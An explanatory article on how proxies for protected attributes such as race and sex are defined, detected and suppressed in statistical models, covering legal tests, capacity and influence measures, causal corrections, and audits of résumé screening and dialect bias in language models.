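# How algorithms detect and suppress proxies for protected characteristics

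## What a proxy is, and why deleting race or sex from the data is not enough

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, who gets an interview and which benefit claims to investigate. The law forbids basing many of these decisions on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, called protected attributes. Leaving those attributes out of the data is the simplest way to comply, but it is seldom enough, because a postcode, a surname or a break in someone's employment record can carry much of the same information, and a model can come to rely on it without anyone intending that. A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that can be used to guess a protected attribute better than chance. Computer scientists have developed many methods for finding proxies and for suppressing them, which means removing or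 weakening the information about the protected attribute that a model can use.

### Models, labels and two kinds of discrimination

Models of this kind learn from records of past cases. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an actuary at a parole board. For each earlier parolee, she records features, which are facts the board knew at the time of release, such as age and education. She also records a label, which is whether a court convicted the parolee again within five years. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that connect features to labels. The resulting model uses those patterns to predict a new prisoner's label from their features.

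The label is an imperfect measure of what the board wants to know, because some people reoffend without being caught and courts sometimes convict the innocent. In hiring, the label can be worse, because it may be an earlier manager's decision or rating. If that manager was prejudiced, a model that accurately predicts the ratings will reproduce the prejudice.

US law recognises two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Direct and indirect discrimination are the rough European equivalents, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

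In 1978, US agencies agreed on a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a group generally shows adverse impact if employers select its members at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Pandya notes in *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination* (2026) that many critics think the rule sacrifices accuracy for simplicity. The rule may also lose its status as official guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House. The Justice Department had attacked the guidelines in a June opinion, but that opinion lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), so employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

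### A rule that never mentions sex

Take an employer with 1,000 applicants, some of whom have a career gap of more than a year.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of over a year | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| No such gap | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The employer rejects everyone with a gap. The rule doesn't mention sex, and the application form need not ask about it. Yet 300 of the 500 women pass (60%), compared with 450 of the 500 men (90%). The ratio of these pass rates is 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold, so the rule fails the four-fifths test.

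Women are half of the applicants but 80% of those with a gap. Guessing "woman" for every applicant with a gap and "man" for everyone else would be right for about 650 of the 1,000, compared with roughly 500 by tossing a coin. So the gap is a proxy for sex, though an imperfect one, since most of the women don't have a gap.

Leaving out the protected attribute and doing nothing else is called fairness through unawareness. It fails because real data contain many other features that correlate with the attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the names on CVs and people's browsing histories. This is called redundant encoding, meaning that other features still carry information about the attribute after it has been deleted.

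### Capacity, use and effect

"Postcode is a proxy for race" could mean that postcodes reveal race, or that a particular model relies on postcodes in place of race. Tschantz distinguishes these two claims, and most of the later argument about proxies depends on the distinction.

Proxy capacity is how well a feature reveals the protected attribute, whether or not any model uses the feature. In the example, a gap has proxy capacity because 80% of people with one are women. Capacity comes in degrees and depends on which population is considered. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a protected attribute across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A vendor uses the feature in a hiring tool and markets the tool worldwide, but most of its customers turn out to be in Atlanta. It is not obvious whether the feature is a proxy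 in this case. Capacity also depends on what other features the model has. The language someone speaks at home is much better evidence of whether they are an immigrant when the model also has their country of residence.

Proxy use is a property of the model. To test for it, an auditor can change the gap on one application from yes to no, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output changes. Under the employer's rule, it always does. Plenty of data have the capacity to serve as a proxy, but no model uses them that way. Weerts and colleagues point out that an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but this doesn't mean every system that uses such photographs exploits it to anyone's disadvantage.

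Whether a model counts as using a proxy can depend on how one tests it. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring software engineers that gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to the applicant's degree subject. Software engineering students program during their studies, so degree subject affects the score through years of experience. A test that changes the subject but holds experience fixed would clear the model of using degree subject as a proxy for sex, because the score barely changes. The model would not pass if the test also let experience change with the subject, since the score would then change too.

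Tschantz also considers the effect on outcomes, called bottom-line impact, which here is the difference between pass rates of 60% and 90%. A model can use a proxy without showing such an effect. If the employer had also given credit for a qualification that more women hold, the pass rates might have been equal, even though some applicants would still have been rejected because of a career gap. Conversely, a disparity can come from another part of the model. To test whether the proxy is responsible, Tschantz suggests running the same model on some data sets with the feature blanked out and others with it left in, then comparing how often the outputs correlate with the protected attribute. The career-gap rule has only one criterion, so blanking it out removes the whole disparity.

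### Why people who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is

Almost everyone who writes about proxy discrimination opposes it, but Tschantz's survey shows that they use the term for different things. The career gap illustrates how much their meanings differ.

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* seems to count any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic as a proxy. By that definition the gap is a proxy, but so are a vast number of other features, as O'Neil concedes. Datta and colleagues also require that the protected characteristic predict the feature. The gap does poorly on this test because only 40% of the women have one, so knowing an applicant's sex leaves it uncertain whether they have a gap. The requirement has an odd consequence. If a gym's changing rooms are single-sex, a locker number reveals its user's sex, but nobody can predict the number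 from the user's sex, so the locker number is not a proxy, although the changing room is.

Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be causally downstream of the protected attribute. The employment gap meets this definition if, say, women take more time out because childcare falls to them. Tschantz gives a counterexample from Walmart. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness seems a good proxy for low healthcare costs, yet neither causes the other, because good health causes both. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses formal logic to define a proxy as a feature whose value lets one infer the attribute in at least one context. The gap would qualify if, for instance, only women had taken such breaks in one particular occupation.

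Correlation with a protected characteristic is not enough to make a variable a proxy for it. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a test for the variant gives some information about race. But a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia uses the test because the variant causes the disease, not as a stand-in for race.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) counts a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful, at least in part, because it tracks the protected attribute. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. People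 join such a group partly because cancer runs in their families, so membership predicts claims because it tracks genetic risk. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included applicants' actual genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if the model included their race instead. Under this definition, the insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetics but not on race, even if most of those who pay more are Black.

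Many people will find that last result too lenient, but Prince and Schwarcz still class the harm to Black applicants as ordinary disparate impact.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers both deliberate and accidental cases. The classic deliberate case is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve neighbourhoods that were mostly African American once the law stopped them from refusing customers by race. In accidental cases, a firm knows that a feature predicts well but not why. These cases are hard to establish, as the dispute over car insurers' use of credit scores shows. Critics say the scores stand in for income and race, while insurers say they measure how careful people are. Prince and Schwarcz mostly side with the insurers, based on the evidence available to them.

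Tschantz does not choose among the definitions. He thinks "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related worries, and he warns that attempts to define, catch and eliminate it as such will end in either an artificially narrow concept or a ban on almost all classification. This is a problem for anyone who offers a proxy detector. The practical remedy is to say whether each method measures capacity, use or effect, because a tool that finds one may miss the others.

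### Simple and complex proxies

The career gap is a simple proxy because it reveals the attribute by itself. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys and later became mixed. Everyone above a certain age who attended the school is a man. Attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, since many of the school's graduates are women, and age alone also reveals little.

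In the extreme case, each feature on its own reveals nothing about the protected characteristic. In one of Tschantz's formal examples, adapted here, one column records a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A second column records 1 if the coin value differs from the person's sex (woman as 1, man as 0), and 0 if they match. Together, the two columns always reveal the person's sex, but a reviewer who checks features one at a time would find no reason to remove either.

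Whether a model can exploit such a combination depends on the learning algorithm. If the protected attribute equals the product of two features, it is hard to recover with an algorithm that can only add weighted features but easy with one that can multiply them. More powerful methods can generally exploit more proxies.

### How a learning algorithm arrives at a substitute

A model can learn to use proxies without being programmed to look for them, because the algorithm gives weight to whatever reduces its prediction errors. When a useful attribute is missing, features that correlate with it reduce those errors.

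Suppose the employer in the career-gap example trains a model on 1,000 past employees, with the same mix of women, men and gaps as in the table, to predict whether a manager rated someone "good". The managers gave that rating to 70% of the men and 50% of the women, whether or not they had a gap. If the employer deletes the sex column, the model has only the gap to predict from. Four in five people with a gap are women, so 54% of that group have a good rating, compared with 62% of the people without a gap, of whom two in five are women. The model will therefore mark people down by eight percentage points for having a gap. Restoring the sex column removes this penalty, because gaps did not affect the ratings. Economists call this kind of error omitted variable bias.

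This is unintentional proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. If a long absence did hurt performance, equally for women and men, the gap would keep its weight when the sex column was restored. A rule that rejects people with gaps would produce the same 0.67 ratio in both cases.

Tschantz shows that comparing a model with and without the protected attribute can mislead about whether a feature is acting as a proxy. If two features carry identical information, a common fitting method called ridge regression splits the weight equally between them. Removing either one doubles the other's weight, so each appears to be a proxy for the other, and only outside knowledge can determine which one is the proxy.

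Deleting the gap as well would not solve the problem. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones, and for genetic risk they mention television habits, spending and location data. They call this inevitable when the protected attribute helps to predict the label and the permitted data do not capture the same information more directly. If sex or race predicts an outcome only because it tracks something measurable, such as a college degree, a model that includes that measurement gains much less from proxies. More data can therefore reduce the problem as well as worsen it. "Inevitable" is too strong for a small model with few features. In the example, the gap recovers eight points of a twenty-point difference between men and women. But a flexible algorithm with thousands of columns can recover far more, and if the label itself differs between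 groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference, as Weerts and colleagues observe.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who argue that deleting every proxy also makes decisions less accurate, because the features that reveal group membership are often legitimately relevant to the decision. This is why there is interest in less drastic methods than deletion.

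### Where suppression can act

Some methods drop a proxy or alter its values before training so that the data reveals less about the protected characteristic. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could trim the values and keep some of the predictive benefit.

Other methods change how the model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, engineers train a second model to guess the protected attribute from the main model's output, and penalise the main model whenever the second model guesses correctly.

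A third group of methods works on the finished model. Post-processing adjusts the model's scores or cut-offs. In a neural network, engineers can also edit the internal numbers that encode each input, so that the protected characteristic is harder to infer from them. These methods suit an organisation that has bought or downloaded a model and cannot afford to retrain it.

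## Tests that find proxy features in tabular data

An engineer has to find a proxy before dropping or altering it. In tabular data, each row is a person and each column is a feature. The simplest tests measure capacity by comparing the columns with a record of who belongs to the protected group, so they don't need a model. Tests of use need the model, or at least its outputs.

### Measuring capacity

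Correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the career-gap example, the correlation between having a gap and being a woman is 0.35. Correlation is easy to compute but can miss nonlinear relationships. If most of the youngest and oldest applicants were women and most of those in between were men, age would reveal a lot about sex, yet the correlation could be zero.

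Mutual information measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of their relationship. Without the forms, an applicant is equally likely to be male or female. Knowing whether the applicant has a gap removes about 9% of that uncertainty.

An auditor can also train a classifier to predict the protected attribute and report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. A classifier that uses only the gap has an AUC of 0.65.

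A classifier can take many columns at once, so it can pick up complex proxies. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same kind of model as the deployed one, because a simpler model may miss combinations that the deployed one can exploit. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports AUCs for classifiers trained on all the unprotected features of several popular research data sets. The AUC was 0.93 for predicting sex in Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, and 0.69 for predicting race in Compas, a set of criminal justice records.

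The difference matters when the labels are biased. The same paper relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identified rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. Relabelling all of the high-earning women raised it to 55 points. Equivalent changes to the Compas labels did not significantly change the gap between racial groups, even at the maximum level of relabelling. A model can reproduce a bias against one group only if its inputs distinguish that group's members from other people. Where the proxies were weak, biased labels tended to worsen the results for both groups.

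An average over a whole column can hide a nearly perfect proxy. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for pairs of columns in the Adult dataset. The best indicator of sex was a person's relationship to the householder, with a score of 0.271, and the best indicator of race was native country, with 0.094. Both scores are low if 1 means that two columns are interchangeable. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "Husband" are men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "Wife" are women. The score for sex is low because more than half of the people are in other categories, most of which include many people of both sexes.

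### The distributional proxy test

Sharma proposes a test designed to find such pockets. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods. The test takes one feature and one group at a time:

1. Split the feature into regions. Each value of a categorical feature is a region. For a numeric feature, sort the records and cut them into equal-sized bins, such as tenths.
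2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and take the highest share.
3. Choose B, the strength of evidence that a region must provide before it counts as revealing the group.
4. Calculate the threshold T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ), where π is the group's base rate, meaning its share of everyone in the data. Flag the feature if the highest share reaches T.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that someone in a region belongs to the group are the odds for the whole population, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the evidence from being in that region. This evidence is the proportion of group members who fall in the region divided by the proportion of non-members who do. T is the group's share of a region where the evidence equals B. A single cut-off for every group, such as 95%, would require evidence of 19 for a group that makes up half of the population, about 614 for a group at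 3%, and 4.75 for one at 80%.

In the career-gap example, 40% of women and 10% of men have a gap, so the evidence is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and women make up 80% of those with one. The test flags the gap at B = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, but not at B = 19, where it is 0.95. A rule that rejects everyone with a gap fails the four-fifths test in both cases. Sharma designed the proxy test for disparate treatment and leaves disparate impact to other methods, so a pass at B = 19 doesn't prove to an employer that the feature is harmless.

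A lot therefore depends on B, which the organisation running the test chooses. Sharma uses 19 in most of the experiments and 3 in one. As a reference point, Sharma suggests calculating the evidence for features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. Lenders have little other guidance. *The Fair Lending Model*, by Black, Bogen and colleagues, draws on 35 interviews to describe how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Sharma cites it for the finding that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists without concrete guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines.

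The size of the regions matters too. If one region holds everyone, the highest share is the base rate, and if each person has their own region, it is always 100%. Small regions can also reach a high share by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing T with a lower confidence bound on the share. For the 250 applicants with a gap, that bound is about 0.76, just above the threshold at B = 3. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, it would be about 0.65, and the same feature would pass.

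### How the test performs

To compare the test with older measures, Sharma generated sets of 10,000 records in which the protected group made up 20% of people. With B = 19, the threshold was 0.826. The comparison used three kinds of feature. In the smooth ramp, the group's share rose steadily with the feature's value. In the local pocket, the group was concentrated in one tenth of the records, near the middle of the feature's range. The third was a rare yes/no value that applied to 1% of people. The results below are for features built with evidence of strength 40 in their most revealing region.

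| Feature | Sharma's statistic | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

The test flags all three features, but the AUC is close to chance for two of them. The result for the feature with the rare value is convincing because 99% of people have the same value, so even the best possible classifier using that feature would have an AUC of only about 0.52.

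The local pocket is a less fair comparison. Sharma computed the AUC of a numeric feature from the order of its raw values, so group members in the middle rank above half of the non-members and below the other half. A decision tree could pick out the middle of the range and reach an AUC of about 0.72. The pocket also fills exactly one of the test's ten bins. If it straddled two bins equally, the group's share in each would be about 52%, and the test would miss it. Sharma acknowledges this weakness and mentions overlapping bins as a fix, but these need a stronger correction for chance findings.

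On the Adult dataset, with B = 19, the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for being male and "Wife" for being female. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women, although the mutual information between that occupation and sex was only 0.004. It flagged Jamaica and Haiti as proxies for being Black, and nine places of origin, including the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam, for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked "United States" above all nine, although only 1% of the people with that value belong to the group, because it also measures how well a value rules out membership.

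The test can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the group. People whose race the census listed as "Other" are 0.8% of the data, which lowers the threshold to 0.137. The test therefore flagged Ecuador, although only 12 of the 45 people from there are in that group. For white people, who are 85.5% of the data, the threshold is 0.991, and the test flagged no values.

The test checks features one at a time, so it would also pass both columns in the coin-toss example, where only the combination reveals a person's sex. Sharma accepts this limitation. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of columns grows.

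### Searching inside a model

A capacity test can't show whether a model uses what a column reveals about the protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats the model as a program and searches it for a component, meaning any intermediate calculation, that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output.

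They explain why with the example of a bank that serves two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends in one white postcode and one Black one, it uses postcodes but not race. If it lends only in the two white postcodes, it uses race by proxy. It could hide this by also offering loans to uninterested people who will probably decline, so that offers no longer correlate with race. Someone who only compared offers by race could not tell this bank from one that doesn't use race, but an auditor who read the model would find a condition that separates white postcodes from Black ones.

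Datta and colleagues measure association with a version of mutual information that equals 1 only if the component and the attribute each determine the other. They require both directions because, with enough columns, the inputs together can reveal almost any attribute, so a one-way definition would flag most models. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the component's value for one person is replaced with its value for another person chosen at random. The career-gap rule has an association of only 0.05 with sex but an influence of 0.375. An auditor sets a minimum for each measure, and the algorithm reports every component that reaches both.

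The definition depends on how the program is written, which seems odd, since two programs can give identical outputs. Datta and colleagues prove that they had little choice. A definition that considers only inputs and outputs can't satisfy four reasonable requirements at once:

- Direct use of the attribute counts as use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it still counts.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
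- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute is in the clear.

The method assumes that nobody is trying to hide a proxy, but someone could do so by rewriting the program.

Some proxies are acceptable, so a person reviews what the search finds. A lender might defend a question about employment as a business necessity. If the reviewer objects to a component, the repair algorithm replaces part of the model, in or near that component, with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its limit.

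To demonstrate this, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Adult without the sex column, as a bank might to predict which applicants have high incomes. The tree split first on relationship status, which was associated with sex and strongly influenced the predictions. The repair kept this split but replaced a later one on education with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status. The repaired model met the limits but would not satisfy a reviewer who objected to any use of "Husband" and "Wife". As Datta and colleagues note, removing the information about sex from the relationship column would have been a better solution.

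They also examined the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about exams for firefighters in New Haven. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Although these associations are small, meeting the lieutenant criterion perfectly predicted that a candidate was not from a minority. The association was low because failing to meet the criterion predicted very little. Catching cases like this therefore requires a low association threshold, which will give people more components to review.

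The search checks every individual expression in a program, but it can miss a proxy spread over many parts that each have little influence. In the worst case the number of components grows exponentially, and Datta and colleagues considered the search infeasible for large neural networks. The auditor also needs full access to the model and data on people's protected attributes.

### Weighted combinations in linear regression

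The search is much easier in linear regression, where the model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the resulting terms. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a component as any sum that includes between 0% and 100% of each term. Fractions matter because 70% of one term plus all of another may track race more closely than either term alone or both in full.

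Association is the squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute. Influence is the component's variance across people divided by the variance of the model's output. The algorithm looks for the most influential component whose association reaches a set minimum. This problem is hard to solve reliably in its exact form, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that overestimates influence. It may raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the chosen limits. Both versions ran in under a second on their data.

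They advise against setting either limit much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so it is less negligible than it sounds. The career gap has an association of 0.12, and its influence is 1 because it is the rule's only criterion. It would easily count as a proxy under this test, although Sharma's test passes it at B = 19.

Yeom and colleagues tried the method on two sets of law-enforcement data. One came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The researchers didn't have the model, so they trained a linear regression on about 290,000 people to imitate it, using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in scores. It contained only weak proxies for race, since no component with an association of 0.04 or more had an influence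 above 0.05.

The method also lets an auditor exempt one input whose use seems justified. When the researchers exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association with race of 0.033 or more, so much of the proxy use came from that one input. A person has to judge whether gang membership deserves the exemption, because the algorithm doesn't assess this. The finding also doesn't show whether the records themselves are biased. This matters because other inputs included arrests, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people.

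The other data set, Communities and Crime, covers 1,994 US communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that measured race directly and trained a model to predict violent crime from the remaining 90. Their protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions, so the model exaggerated the relationship.

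One component made from 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, while the best single input had an association of only 0.73. This is good evidence that complex proxies arise in practice, and that checking columns separately understates how much information about race a model can encode. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because closely related variables yielded proxies nearly as strong.

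### Testing prices from outside

Regulators often see only a model's outputs. One test they can use relies on the same comparison that showed the career gap was a stand-in for sex in the managers' ratings. An auditor regresses the model's price on the factors that are supposed to explain it, first without the protected attribute and then with it, and checks whether any factor's coefficient shifts.

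Auditors usually treat the two regressions as independent when they test whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that this overstates the uncertainty about the shift, which makes proxies harder to detect. The error arises because both regressions use the same prices, and a pricing algorithm normally gives the same price every time for the same customer profile.

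Because of this error, the usual formula flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois when applied to their quoted premiums. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 of them the shift was also large enough to matter by Huang and Hooker's standard. After controlling for risk and geography, they also found that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority ZIP codes than in white ones. They had data on ZIP codes rather than individual customers and used a stand-in for the protected attribute, so they present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

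### Setting the proxy by intervention

The methods so far rely on associations in data. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a model as free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of its outputs would be the same whatever value someone set the proxy to. In symbols, P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′, where R is the output and P is the proxy. The "do" means that the value is set from outside, which cuts the proxy's link to its usual causes but keeps its effects on other features. One reason to intervene on the proxy rather than the protected characteristic is that an experimenter can't set a person's race but can easily change the name on a CV.

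Take the earlier hiring model, in which degree subject affects the score through years of programming experience. Suppose that a computing degree adds two years of experience, and that the model scores applicants on experience alone. By this definition the model discriminates by proxy although it never sees the subject, so deleting the subject column doesn't help. The remedy is to keep the column and subtract its effect:

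score = years of experience − 2 × (1 for a computing degree, 0 otherwise)

A computing graduate with five years of experience now scores the same as an applicant without a computing degree who has three, and changing an applicant's degree subject no longer changes the score. Kilbertus and colleagues derive this correction for any linear model. If the proxy adds β to another feature, the coefficient of the proxy must be −β times the coefficient of that feature. Leaving the proxy out is enough only when it has no effect on the other inputs. An employer might reasonably object that the graduate's extra two years of programming are real. The derivation can't resolve this objection, because it relies on someone's decision that degree subject should not count.

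The figure of two years is also hard to estimate. If sex affected both the choice of subject and, by some other route, the amount of experience, part of the difference in average experience between people with and without a computing degree would be due to sex rather than the degree. An auditor needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, to know what to correct for.

Data alone can't always determine the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that no statistic computed from the data can distinguish, because both produce exactly the same data and the same best predictor. In one, the protected attribute affects the prediction only through a feature that people accept as a legitimate reason for a difference. In the other, it also affects the prediction in a way that bypasses that feature.

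The paper's example of a legitimate reason comes from admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher than men's. This clears the university only if one accepts choice of department as a legitimate reason. The causal method makes such assumptions explicit, but it works only if the causal graph is right, and the paper includes no experiments on real data.

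## Finding stereotypes, demographic cues and biased labels in text and records

A résumé has no columns to compare with a protected attribute, so an auditor has to find out whether a reader or a language model can infer that attribute from its wording. Text can also state stereotypes outright, which requires a different kind of detector. In any data set, the labels can be biased even if the inputs are fine.

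### Cues that survive when the name is gone

Some employers remove names from résumés before assessing them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well this hides an applicant's ethnicity and gender. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, none of which required a particular language or ethnicity, and used a language model to write a neutral résumé for each. They made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The entries suggested that the applicant was Chinese, Malay, Indian or white, and male or female. For example, one variant for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs, while one for a Malay woman lists Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. None of the 4,000 variants contained names, and all the variants for a given job had the same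 qualifications and work history.

The researchers first measured proxy capacity by having models predict each applicant's ethnicity and sex. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of "Malay" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of Malay applicants whom the model identifies as Malay. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged here over the groups, and a perfect score is 1. The models tested on this task scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex.

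To see which entries gave the applicants away, the researchers removed one category at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

| Entries left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
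| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity. But the experiment removed languages last, so the score of 0.130 is for a résumé with no cues left. It doesn't show that deleting only languages would hide ethnicity, and volunteering at a mosque would presumably still reveal it for some applicants. Sex has something closer to a complex proxy, since activities, volunteering and hobbies each add to what the model can infer.

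People can read these cues too. The researchers asked 32 professionals in Singapore, 29 of them Chinese, to assess five résumés each. When every entry was visible, they achieved an F1 of 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for sex. The score for sex evidently excludes the 22.5% of cases in which they answered "cannot determine".

### Whether the cues change hiring decisions

Tan and colleagues then gave 18 models two hiring tasks. In the first, a model compared each variant with the neutral résumé for the same job, which lacked the extra section. A model that ignored this section would choose each résumé half of the time. In occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women, variants suggesting a Chinese applicant won 64.8% of comparisons, compared with 60.8% for white, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian applicants. The models therefore chose résumés with the extra section more often whichever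 ethnicity it suggested, but how much more often varied by ethnicity. Across all jobs, the gap between a model's most and least favoured of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

In the second task, shortlisting, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for a job. If the extra entries made no difference, every résumé for a job would tie and every group would reach 100%. The average was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. The gap is the better measure of unequal treatment, because the low average mostly reflects how easily irrelevant details change a score. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tasks. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the shortlisting.

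The models may have been rewarding useful skills, since a robotics club might suggest technical ability. To check this, the researchers reran the comparisons on four models with résumés that added only a line about languages. The version with Chinese languages won most often in all four models, though the gap between groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. An employer could still argue that Mandarin is useful in a country where 74% of people are Chinese, even if the job description doesn't ask for it.

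Asking models to give reasons before deciding did not help. The average gap rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tasks, but about as many models improved as got worse, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical entries, so these numbers measure how sensitive models are to obvious cues, not how much discrimination happens in practice. Models don't always favour the majority group. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that some models favoured Black and female applicants over other equally qualified applicants in certain occupations.

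### Dialect as a cue to race

An applicant's grammar can reveal as much about protected characteristics as their hobbies can. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent rules. For example, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, including GPT-4, texts in this dialect and in standard American English. Some of the texts had the same meaning in both dialects. The researchers asked the models what the writers were like, without mentioning race.

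The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans in surveys of Americans going back to 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. The researchers ran the same tests with Appalachian English and with text that contained errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

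When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Both models had undergone human-feedback training, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor and found that this training had improved the model's descriptions of African Americans but had no significant effect on its associations with the dialect.

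Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 short texts, each written in both standard and African American English. The models were 77 percentage points less likely to call a text's tone professional when it was in African American English, and about 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable. Every model shifted in the same direction on both questions. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, which would not follow from simply equating a professional tone with standard English. Eighteen rated the African American English texts as more toxic, which matters for content moderation.

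The same models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, so an audit that swapped only names would have missed the penalty for dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias easiest to check for.

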